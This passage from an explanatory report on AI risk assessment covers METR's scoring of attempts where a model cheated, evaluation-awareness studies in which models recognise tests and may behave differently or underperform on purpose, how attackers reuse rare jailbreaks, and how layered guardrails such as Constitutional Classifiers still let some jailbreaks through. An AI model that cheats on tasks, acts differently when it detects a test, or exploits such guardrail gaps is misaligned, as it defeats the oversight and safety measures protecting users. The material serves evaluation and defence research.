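| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting attempts in which the model cheated as failures makes sense for an employer who wants work done within the rules. Someone worried about a model that breaks rules to reach a goal might prefer to count them as successes. Neither method shows whether the model could have solved the task honestly, which is what a test of ability is meant to measure. Discarding the attempts avoids choosing between the two, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Such tasks were already scarce, as the news site The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16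 hours or more.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It instead used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours" in a risk assessment would not know that the figure depended on a scoring rule, or that METR had relied on other evidence for its conclusion.

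### A trial with too few successes

Benchmarks cannot show whether a model helps a beginner do something dangerous in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this question with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models of the time, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked for eight weeks, without human guidance, on five tasks that represent the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completion of three core tasks.

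Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) is 0.79. If one more person with the models had finished and one fewer without them, the rates would have been 6.5% and 5.3%, and the models would have appeared to help.

With only nine successes, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from 0.24 to 2.62. Multiplying the 6.6% success rate with the internet alone by these bounds gives a rate with the models of about 1.6% to 17%. The trial is therefore consistent with the models reducing a beginner's chance of success or more than doubling it. "No significant difference" means only that the data did not rule out zero effect.

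Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of participants would succeed without the models and 40.4% with them. Far fewer succeeded, and the researchers calculated afterwards that, at the success rate they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that people with AI were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so the AI may have made no difference, but the estimated probability that it helped at least a little is 86%. People with AI also got further on average, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. These analyses suggest modest help, but they are weaker evidence than the planned comparison because the researchers chose the pooled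 analysis after seeing how few people finished.

The upper end of the interval is probably the most useful result, since it makes a fivefold average improvement on such tasks unlikely. But it applies only to these beginners and to models from mid-2025. The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and participants had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of worst-case risk. A company that cites the trial in a release decision about a 2026 model would have to argue separately that the newer model is no more helpful.

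### When the tester is the weak point

The participants may also not have used the models effectively. Forty per cent of those with access never uploaded a picture for a model to analyse. Participants obtained step-by-step instructions for growing cells but struggled with a task that relied on the models to analyse DNA sequences, which the models often got wrong. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so extra time with them would probably not have been enough. Hong and colleagues suggest that effective use may take more skill than four hours of training provided. The trial may therefore underestimate what a practised user could do, and a beginner may achieve less than benchmarks written by experts indicate.

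This problem, known as under-elicitation, also occurs with professional testers. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings on 14 benchmarks with those from an earlier project called HELM. The rankings agreed fairly well on ten benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the average was only 0.25 on the other four, which required free answers in an exact form. The lower agreement probably arose because HELM had shown the models worked examples first and Desai and colleagues had not. Only three models were in both data sets, so the figures are rough, but they illustrate how a model can lose points for the form of an otherwise correct answer.

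A model that succeeds at a task has shown that it has the ability, but it may also have abilities that a particular test did not bring out. Suppose a tester at the chatbot company writes all the hostile prompts in English and moves on after one refusal. If the model produces no slur, the reason may be that the tester gave up too soon or did not try Polish. A useful test report would record who tried, in which languages, for how long and with what tools. The testers could also search for the approach that works best on each model before they start counting results.

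### Models that recognise tests

All of these inferences assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as it does with real users. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model several questions about every transcript, such as whether the interaction had a practical purpose or was an assessment, and scored the transcript by the share of "test" answers.

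They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. Under-elicitation matters here too, because a fixed set of questions chosen for one model lowered the measured ability of others by up to 0.08.

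The real conversations behind these figures came from public collections, which may differ from a company's own traffic. The models also responded to the style of the transcripts. The identity of the model that wrote the assistant's side of a real conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, although it should have had no effect. And a model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider whether it is being tested if nobody asks.

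Some models consider, unprompted, whether they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming. They also cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases where the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

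However, a transcript with no mention of a test is poor evidence that the model took the conversation for a real one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six open models, whose inner workings researchers can inspect. They found a pattern in every model that separated test prompts from real ones better than chance. Yet a second model, acting as judge, found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts. The strength of the internal pattern barely predicted which answers would mention a test. When the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern in four of the models, mentions generally increased, so the pattern appears to have some influence on what a model writes.

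Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes a model's behaviour. A model might behave better because it has detected a test, or worse because it has inferred that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It might also underperform on purpose when a high score would trigger restrictions. Li and colleagues measured only the ability to recognise tests, but they cite several experiments in which changing the internal signals for test recognition also changed safety-related behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a replication on 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often.

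A possible remedy is to build tests from real conversations by removing the last answer and having the new model write another. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style remained even when they replaced the last nine messages. The chatbot company could avoid this problem by using logs from its own chatbot, if its privacy rules allow it.

### How many clean trials are enough

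Suppose that none of these problems applies. The definition is sound, the scoring is correct, and the model treats a test like any other conversation. The company still has to decide how many trials to run. Let p be the true probability of a slur in one conversation. If the conversations are independent, the probability of n clean ones in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run that long would happen only 5% of the time:

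(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean conversations, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, it needs about 300,000 clean conversations. Even that rate would allow up to ten slurs in a million conversations a year.

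Small tests therefore miss rare failures most of the time. If the chatbot produces a slur in one conversation out of 10,000, a test with 1,000 conversations will find no slurs about 90% of the time. If a single slur appears in the large test, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the company would need roughly 474,000 conversations with no more than one slur to support the same claim.

Someone also has to read the answers. The law student who labelled posts by hand took six minutes per post, and at that pace one annotator would need 30,000 hours to read 300,000 answers. The company would probably use a classifier instead. If the classifier catches only 80% of slurs, a run in which it flags nothing is weaker evidence. The bound becomes 3/(0.8n), and the number of conversations needed rises to 375,000.

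The trials must also be independent. If testers write 300 prompts and run each one 1,000 times, they get 300,000 answers but test only 300 situations. When some prompts are far more dangerous than others, testers may learn little more about new prompts from those answers than they would from 300 trials, and 300 trials without a failure give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate.

The rule of three applies only to conversations drawn from the same population as the test, so its bound does not hold for hostile users. An attacker looks for the rare prompt that works and then reuses it. Suppose one phrasing in a million makes the chatbot produce a slur. A test with 300,000 randomly chosen phrasings would find no slurs about 74% of the time, and the company could then correctly report a rate below 1 in 100,000 for random phrasings. Then a user finds the phrasing and posts it on a forum. If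 1,000 of the year's million conversations use it, the chatbot produces 1,000 slurs, a hundred times the maximum of 10 implied by the bound.

A larger random sample does not solve this, because users change their behaviour once they learn what works. Red-teaming is closer to what attackers do, but it gives no comparable bound. Kasirzadeh (2024) points out in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* that red-teaming depends on the testers' expertise and creativity, which may not match an attacker's, and that users' inputs may differ substantially from the testers'. If the testers find nothing, the company can report how skilled they were and how long they searched. This is useful evidence about how hard an attack is, but turning it into a failure rate requires assumptions about who will attack.

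### An early critique of AI Safety Levels

Kasirzadeh made this point in a broader critique of the first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards required at higher levels. Level 1 was for narrow systems such as chess programs, level 2 for the general-purpose models of the time, and level 3 for models with certain advanced dangerous capabilities. Kasirzadeh treated the scheme as a measurement model because nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly. The company inferred the risk from test results, red-teaming and the circumstances of use, and expressed it as a level.

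The policy defined a catastrophe as devastation that a model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition excluded harm that a model causes indirectly, and harm from several models that are each below the threshold but dangerous in combination. The policy did not rigorously justify its figures, and the company had not yet worked out level 4 and above. The most serious error would be to place a model at too low a level, because it would then get weaker safeguards than it needed. Kasirzadeh proposed linking developers' financial obligations to how accurately they classify their models.

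The critique was an argument about the policy's design and did not measure how often the levels were wrong. A direct test of reliability would have been to give several independent teams the same evidence and compare the levels they assigned.

Anthropic has since replaced that version, and Li and colleagues cite version 3.1, in force from 2 April 2026. Some of the critique's details are therefore out of date, but later evidence that models can recognise tests supports its doubts about red-teaming. Outside evaluators have also begun to publish their own judgements, which partly addresses the concern about developers classifying their own models. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication and could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.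 METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review, but warns the public not to rely on the arrangement as formal oversight.

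## From test results to a risk estimate and an acceptable level

METR could judge GPT-5.6 Sol against OpenAI's "Critical" threshold because OpenAI had written the threshold down beforehand. Such a threshold describes what a model can do, but not how many people would use that ability to cause harm or how often they would succeed. To decide whether a model is safe enough, a developer has to estimate harm from the test results and compare the estimate with a limit. Risk managers call the rules for this comparison risk acceptance criteria. American regulators in aviation and nuclear power had numerical criteria by the 1980s, and much of the work on AI starts from examples like theirs.

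### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, convert this to one such failure in 114,155 years of non-stop flying by a single aircraft. For British nuclear plants, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

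Between those two figures, the operator has to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. If a plant's risk is 1 in 100,000 and a new pump would halve it at a modest price, the operator has to install the pump, even though the risk is already well under the upper limit. Critics find the principle vague and blame it for excessive caution. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that the British regulator nevertheless relies on it more than on numerical limits, and judges each plant individually. The American regulator puts more weight on numbers, and requires operators to show that they keep the risk of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

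A numerical limit also needs to specify which risks it covers. US regulators originally set separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three rocket launch hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for the combined risk. The permitted total rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but a launch with a debris risk of 60 in a million and almost no other risk would now pass, whereas it would have failed under the old rule.

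Acceptable risk levels differ widely between industries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found limits ranging from 1 in a million per year, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion per year, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. An AI regulator who wanted to copy an existing limit would first have to decide which of these cases a language model resembles. Shipping regulators instead worked out how much benefit should offset one death, using airline revenue to measure benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefit if much of that benefit comes from scientific advances that earn the developer little.

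Nobody can check a limit of one failure per billion flight-hours by observing flights alone, because the rule of three would require three billion flight-hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of the parts. If an aircraft has three independent systems for the same job, and each fails once in 1,000 flight-hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. For this calculation, engineers need records of how often each part fails, a diagram of how the parts depend on each other, and good reasons to think that one failure does not cause the next. They later learn from accidents and near misses whether the calculation was wrong.

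AI developers have little of this. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that a power grid divides into generators, transformers and breakers with known failure rates, while a modern AI model has no such parts. Developers also have few past incidents to learn from and cannot assume that safeguards fail independently. If the chatbot company installed three filters that each missed one hostile prompt in 1,000, an attacker might well find a prompt that all three miss, particularly if the filters had learned from similar examples.

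The company could still set a numerical limit for slurs. If it allows ten a year in a million conversations, staff can search the logs to check whether the true number is closer to ten or to 100. They have no such record for the risk that a leaflet leads to an attack on a mosque, so any figure for that risk would rest largely on expert judgement.

### Thresholds for ability and limits on risk

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly avoid estimating risk directly. Instead, they use capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could give a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon. The amount of computation used in training is a cruder proxy for risk. The EU AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk and places extra duties on their developers. Koessler and colleagues accept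 computation as a first filter but consider it too indirect a measure of harm to decide whether a model should be released.

The risk from a model can change even if its capabilities stay the same. For example, a model might get the same score on a cybersecurity test this year and next, while the number of criminals using it doubles and fewer hospitals keep their software up to date. The model would fall on the same side of a capability threshold in both years, even though it had become more dangerous.

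The main advantage of capability thresholds is that testers can measure what a model does far more reliably than they can predict what people will do with it, and can do so before release. However, Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and seldom asked how likely that harm was. A company can therefore set one threshold for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons without noticing that one permits far more expected harm than the other. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) add in *Risk Tiers* that capability tests may miss the risks of a model with very uneven abilities. A capability threshold would be useless for the chatbot's rule, because any model that writes fluent English can write a slur and every candidate would therefore be over the threshold.

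A limit on risk avoids these problems because it refers to the harm itself. A company can measure different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. It also has to commit to the limit before it knows the estimate. Without a limit, a company that has spent a year on a model is likely to accept whatever risk it finds.

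The same incentive can still distort the estimate, because a company that can no longer move the limit may be tempted to choose more favourable assumptions. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate separate steps on the way to harm, which would make it harder for one person to skew the overall estimate. The necessary information is also split between developers, who know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about attackers and about weaknesses in public services. Even with better data, somebody has to decide how much harm is acceptable in return for which benefits.

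Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using both. A developer should set a limit on risk, use it to work out its capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds for its decisions until risk estimates improve. In the framework Campos and colleagues describe, the developer chooses a risk tolerance, then pairs a key risk indicator, usually a test of the model's ability, with a key control indicator, which measures the safeguards. In their fictional example, a model that reaches 60% on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, needs a specified level of protection against theft to keep the risk of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. Fixing any two of the three values (risk tolerance, risk indicator and control indicator) determines the third. If the model later reaches 80%, the developer has to strengthen its security or accept more risk. If it cannot strengthen security enough,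 Campos and colleagues want it to pause development.

Finding the 60% threshold is the difficult part. Campos and colleagues propose surveying experts, who would judge, for instance, which task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large company by ten percentage points. The threshold would be expressed as a test result, but it would include all the error in the experts' judgement. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that current methods make it hard to establish links between test results and risk.

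The method can also vary with the danger. Caputo and colleagues recommend sorting models into risk tiers, each with its own safeguards. They would define the tiers by probability and severity where the data allow, by representative scenarios where the numbers would be too uncertain, and by capabilities only where neither works. They consider cybersecurity a good candidate for numerical estimates because organisations already report attacks and minor harms will probably appear before major ones. For dangers with little history, Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose a probability band, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100", and write down the assumptions behind it. Another assessor can then challenge a specific assumption instead of the whole estimate.

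Few of these ideas have reached company policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders can verify. In aviation, the regulator sets the limit and the manufacturer must meet it. Campos et al. and Koessler et al. want regulators to do the same for AI eventually. Until then, a developer that releases a model without publishing a limit still accepts some level of risk, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

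### A worked estimate

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer expects 100 serious attempts a year to misuse its model for a particular kind of attack. Of these, 5% get past the safeguards, and 1% of those succeed but would have failed without the model.

100 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05 incidents a year

That is one incident every 20 years. The developer's limit is one every ten years (0.1 a year), so the model appears to pass comfortably. But each of the three factors is an estimate that could be three times too high or too low.

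| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 33 | 100 | 300 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 1.7% | 5% | 15% |
| Share of those that succeed because of the model | 0.33% | 1% | 3% |
| Incidents per year | 0.002 | 0.05 | 1.35 |

The true figure could be one incident in about 540 years or four incidents in three years. An error of this size is quite plausible, because even the randomised trial by Hong and colleagues left an elevenfold range for how much the models changed a beginner's chance of success.

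The ends of the range are unlikely, because all three estimates would have to be wrong by the full amount in the same direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a factor of three covering 95% of the possibilities for each estimate, the 95% range for the product is about 0.0075 to 0.34 incidents a year. The chance that the true rate exceeds the limit is then about 24%. The average is 0.08 incidents a year, higher than the central estimate, because tripling the rate adds more incidents than dividing it by three removes. Independence is doubtful, however, because if somebody publishes a working jailbreak, more people may try an attack and a larger share of them will get past the safeguards.

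More testing might not show whether the risk is below the limit. Even if the developer knew exactly how many attempts get past its safeguards, uncertainty in the other two factors would leave a range from 0.006 to 0.45. If it knew two of the factors exactly, the range would still run from 0.017 to 0.15, which includes the limit.

The calculation is more useful in reverse. With 300 attempts and a 3% success rate, the model would cause nine incidents a year if nothing stopped the attackers. To keep that below 0.1, the safeguards may let through at most 1.1% of attempts. This gives the engineers a target that holds even if the estimates of attempts and success rate are both three times too low, and it could serve as a key control indicator in the scheme of Campos and colleagues. The formula also helps the developer compare options, because halving the share of attempts that get through halves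 the expected number of incidents, whatever the other two factors are.

The release decision depends heavily on the safety margin. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one, to allow for weak testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often leave it out. In the example, the model would narrowly pass with a twofold margin and fail with a tenfold one. The developer should therefore choose the margin before making the estimate.

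Ziosi and colleagues also warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and suggest more precision than the evidence supports. If the developer published only "0.05, below the limit of 0.1", a reader might think the figure was as precise as an aircraft engineer's. Publishing the three factors and their ranges as well would let the reader see that the number of attempts is a guess, and perhaps ask a government agency for a better estimate.

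The limit in the example covers one kind of attack. A developer with three such risks, each estimated at 0.05 incidents a year, would pass three separate checks while expecting 0.15 incidents a year in total. According to Ziosi and colleagues, company frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time and seldom specify how to combine them. Adding risks is simple when the incidents are of the same kind, but it is much harder to combine a cyberattack with an invasion of privacy. Researchers have also not settled whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to rule out a model.

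### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Because total risk is hard to estimate, developers often consider only marginal risk, the difference their model makes. This is reasonable for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, because a new model can't be blamed for all of them. Koessler and colleagues want the difference expressed in absolute numbers, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

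The result depends on which baseline a developer chooses. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models, explicitly or by implication. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI could relax its own safeguards if another developer released a model with similarly dangerous abilities and weaker protection. It would do so only if the overall risk of severe harm did not meaningfully increase, and it would announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

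There is some sense in this, because an attacker whom one company turns away can go to the other. But small increases add up. Suppose existing models together cause 0.05 incidents a year and society would accept 0.1. A new model adds 0.02, which its developer considers small. The next developer takes 0.07 as its baseline and adds another 0.02. After three releases the total is 0.11, and after ten it is 0.25, though every developer has correctly reported a small marginal risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger and recommends that developers state whether their baseline includes existing AI models. The third developer would have seen that the total had passed the limit if it had used a fixed baseline from before modern AI.

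One drawback of a fixed baseline is that, as more people learn and work with AI, researchers may struggle to find volunteers whose performance shows what people could do without it. Developers could report both comparisons, one to show what a release adds and the other to show how much risk has accumulated.

Comparisons with competitors have further problems. Williams and colleagues point out that a company would need to know how capable a competitor's model is and how well its safeguards work, and companies find both hard to assess even in their own models. Two models with different strengths can also be more dangerous together than either is alone. And some harms grow with the number of users. If the chatbot's million conversations add to those on rival services instead of replacing them, the public sees ten more slurs a year.

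European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, under a principle called GAMAB (French for "globally at least as good"). A new system must not be more dangerous than the current state of the art, so the standard can only stay level or rise. The AI companies' clauses can lower the standard, because one developer with weak safeguards can give all the others a reason to weaken theirs.

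### Deciding when nobody can rule out the danger

Sometimes a developer has to act before it knows whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the stricter safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 while it was still determining whether the model required them. According to Williams and colleagues, Anthropic explained that models take longer to assess as they get closer to a threshold. In February 2026, OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026).

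This reverses the burden of proof, so the developer needs evidence that the model is safe before it leaves safeguards off. In an invented example, stricter safeguards cost £1 million and would prevent £20 million of expected harm if the model is over the threshold. They are worth the cost when the chance that it is over the threshold exceeds 5%. A team that is 80% sure the model is below the threshold should still apply them, because that leaves a 20% chance that it is over.

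Precaution becomes more burdensome at higher levels. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported OpenAI's statement that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the level above "High". OpenAI classified the model as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and AFP reported the start of a limited release two days later. The classification restricted who could use the model's full cyber capabilities but did not prevent a release.

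"Cannot rule out" is also a vague basis for a decision. It could mean a probability of 5% or 60%, which might justify very different safeguards. As models approach the maximum scores on the available tests, developers will be able to rule out less and less, so the phrase may come to apply to every new model. A rough probability, with the evidence for it, would give outsiders more to evaluate.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed commitments. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February 2026, is a complete rewrite built on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

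The change follows reasoning already in the policy. The 2025 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection, on the grounds that the additional risk would be small. A pause by one company may achieve little if its competitors carry on, and it could leave the lead to less careful developers. But the objections to comparing risk with competitors also apply here. Anthropic would have to judge how far ahead it is, and each company could cite the others as its reason to continue.

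With the new condition, the rule is also no longer a risk acceptance criterion, under which the same estimated risk leads to the same decision. Under version 3.0, the company could pause development of one model and, a year later, continue developing another with the same risk and the same inadequate safeguards, depending on how close a competitor is. Readers may learn more about the danger from Risk Reports, but the reports do not set a point at which the company must stop development.

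Critics had found the voluntary policies too weak even before this. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examined five companies' documents, including Anthropic's policy of March 2025. It concluded that they fell short of what mature fields expect of a risk assessment, even though those fields face smaller catastrophes and their systems cannot actively subvert the assessment. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, titled its 2026 report on version 3.0 *The end of voluntary pauses*. A defender could reply that a pledge no company would keep under competitive pressure protects nobody. That would be a reason to let a regulator set the limit, as in aviation, where a manufacturer cannot waive a safety requirement just because a competitor is about to launch.

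### Safety cases

A developer that decides to release a model can explain its decision in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. The chatbot company might claim that users will see no more than ten slurs across a million conversations over the coming year.

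| Part of the argument | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use will produce at most five slurs | 600,000 test conversations, based on past logs, without a slur | Next year's users write in other languages |
| Hostile users will obtain at most five | Six specialists searched for four weeks and found no way to get one | An outsider finds a method and publishes it |
| Staff will notice if either figure is wrong | The monitoring program caught 80% of slurs in a trial | The program does not recognise new slang |

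The case is weak on hostile users because that claim depends on red-teaming, which gives no statistical bound. The claim about ordinary use does have a bound, since 600,000 clean conversations support a rate below five in a million.

Clymer and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, suggest a way to connect such searches to risk. In their example, a developer asks a red team to get past the safeguards and uses the results to estimate how much effort this takes. A quantitative model then estimates how many would-be attackers would give up at that level of effort, and how much risk remains. For the invented developer with 100 attempts a year, this would replace the guess of 5% with an estimate based on evidence. The estimate would still depend on assumptions about attackers' patience and skill, and it would be out of date as soon as somebody shared a working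 method. The developer in their example therefore keeps updating the estimate after release, so that it can respond quickly to new threats.

British nuclear operators must submit safety cases to their regulator for review and update them when they make significant changes to a plant. AI developers so far write safety cases mainly under their own policies, and only for some risks. The author of an AI safety case usually wants to release the model, and may look harder for evidence that supports the claim than for evidence against it. An independent reviewer with access to the model and the test records could correct for some of this bias.

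Even a careful reviewer can only check the dangers that a safety case mentions. Ziosi and colleagues draw on criticism by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that safety cases lose much of their value when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. Engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies, whose failure modes they largely knew. A safety case for an AI model can be sound in every part and still omit the failure that eventually happens, and its orderly structure may make readers overconfident.

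When developers assess risk also matters. They often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and Ziosi and colleagues report that little is known about how companies approve such use. A safety case completed just before public release does not cover the months in which the developer's own staff were already using the model. Campos and colleagues want developers to set their limits and plan their safeguards even earlier, before the final training run, because some harms could occur during training and because commercial pressure is greatest when a finished model is ready for release.

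## How guardrails work and what they cost to run

In the worked estimate, the developer had to keep the share of misuse attempts that get past its safeguards below about 1.1%. Companies try to reach targets like this by combining several guardrails, since one may catch what another misses. Each additional check takes computing power and usually time, so a company has to decide how many checks to run.

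### One request, five layers

Suppose a user asks the chatbot for a leaflet that calls for violence against the neighbours because of their religion. The first guardrail is refusal training. The developer has beforehand shown the model many prohibited requests followed by refusals, and adjusted it until it usually declines. This adds almost nothing to the cost of a request. But a model that declines a plainly worded request may comply when the request is reworded.

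An input classifier checks a request before the model starts to answer. If it blocks the request, the company saves the cost of generating an answer. However, its decision is based only on the request's wording, and "a leaflet about the people next door" gives little indication of whether the leaflet would be harmful.

If the request passes, the model generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model may still refuse at this point. If it doesn't, the output check comes next.

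An output classifier checks the text of the leaflet itself, so it is more likely to find the call for violence. The company can hold the answer back until the check finishes, which makes every user wait, or it can check the answer as it appears and stop it partway, by which time the user may already have read something harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that their output classifier stopped the answer too late in 1.17% of jailbreak attempts. An output classifier can also miss an answer whose meaning depends on the question, such as "Tonight would be best" in reply to a user who asked when to burn down the shop.

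The last layer is account monitoring, in which staff or a program looks for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers. It can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows, such as twenty refused requests for versions of the same leaflet. It usually comes too late to prevent the first successful misuse, and a user who loses one account may open another. Anthropic's announcement of the same research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), says the company could monitor accounts this way and update the classifiers when an investigation finds a weakness.

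Sharma and colleagues measured how much some of these layers add to each other. They took a random tenth of the prompts that hostile testers had used to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran them with different layers switched on.

| Layers in place | Share of prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
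| Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The output classifier stopped three quarters of the attempts that had passed the input classifier, so the two do not just duplicate each other. The first figure is surprisingly low for a model with no guardrails, probably because many testers had changed their questions so much to avoid the classifiers that even an unguarded model gave no harmful answer. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so a usable product would probably not reach 0.5% with the same classifiers.

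### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to train classifiers without first collecting thousands of real attacks. They wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, it lists acquiring restricted chemicals as blocked and explaining school chemistry as allowed. A language model generated requests and answers for both kinds of entry. Software then translated and rephrased these examples or rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and the researchers trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the results.

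Anthropic tested a later, less strict version of the classifiers on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. It reports that 86% succeeded against a model with refusal training alone, and 4.4% against the same model with the classifiers. About 440 prompts still worked, and a user who wants a single answer needs only one of them.

The researchers worried more about universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most prohibited requests in a domain, and it matters because making a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of 50 steps, all of which have to succeed. They assume that a beginner with full help from a model completes each step with a probability of 95%. With the classifiers in place, they assume full help on 60% of the steps and partial help on the rest, which gives a 50% chance per step. The average chance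 per step is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The probability of completing all 50 steps falls from 0.95^50, about 8%, to 0.77^50, about 2 in a million. The calculation assumes that failed steps can't be retried, so the real reduction is probably much smaller. Sharma and colleagues present the calculation only as an illustration.

The classifiers increased the cost of computing by an estimated 23.7%. The researchers calculated this from Anthropic's prices per token and the average length of 1,000 exchanges with real users, about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. The input classifier has to read all 19,300, so reading input accounts for most of the cost. The percentage therefore depends mainly on how cheap the classifier is compared with the model it guards. The classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is smaller than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model they guarded. At this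 rate, a company that spent £1 million a year on computing would have paid another £237,000 for guardrails.

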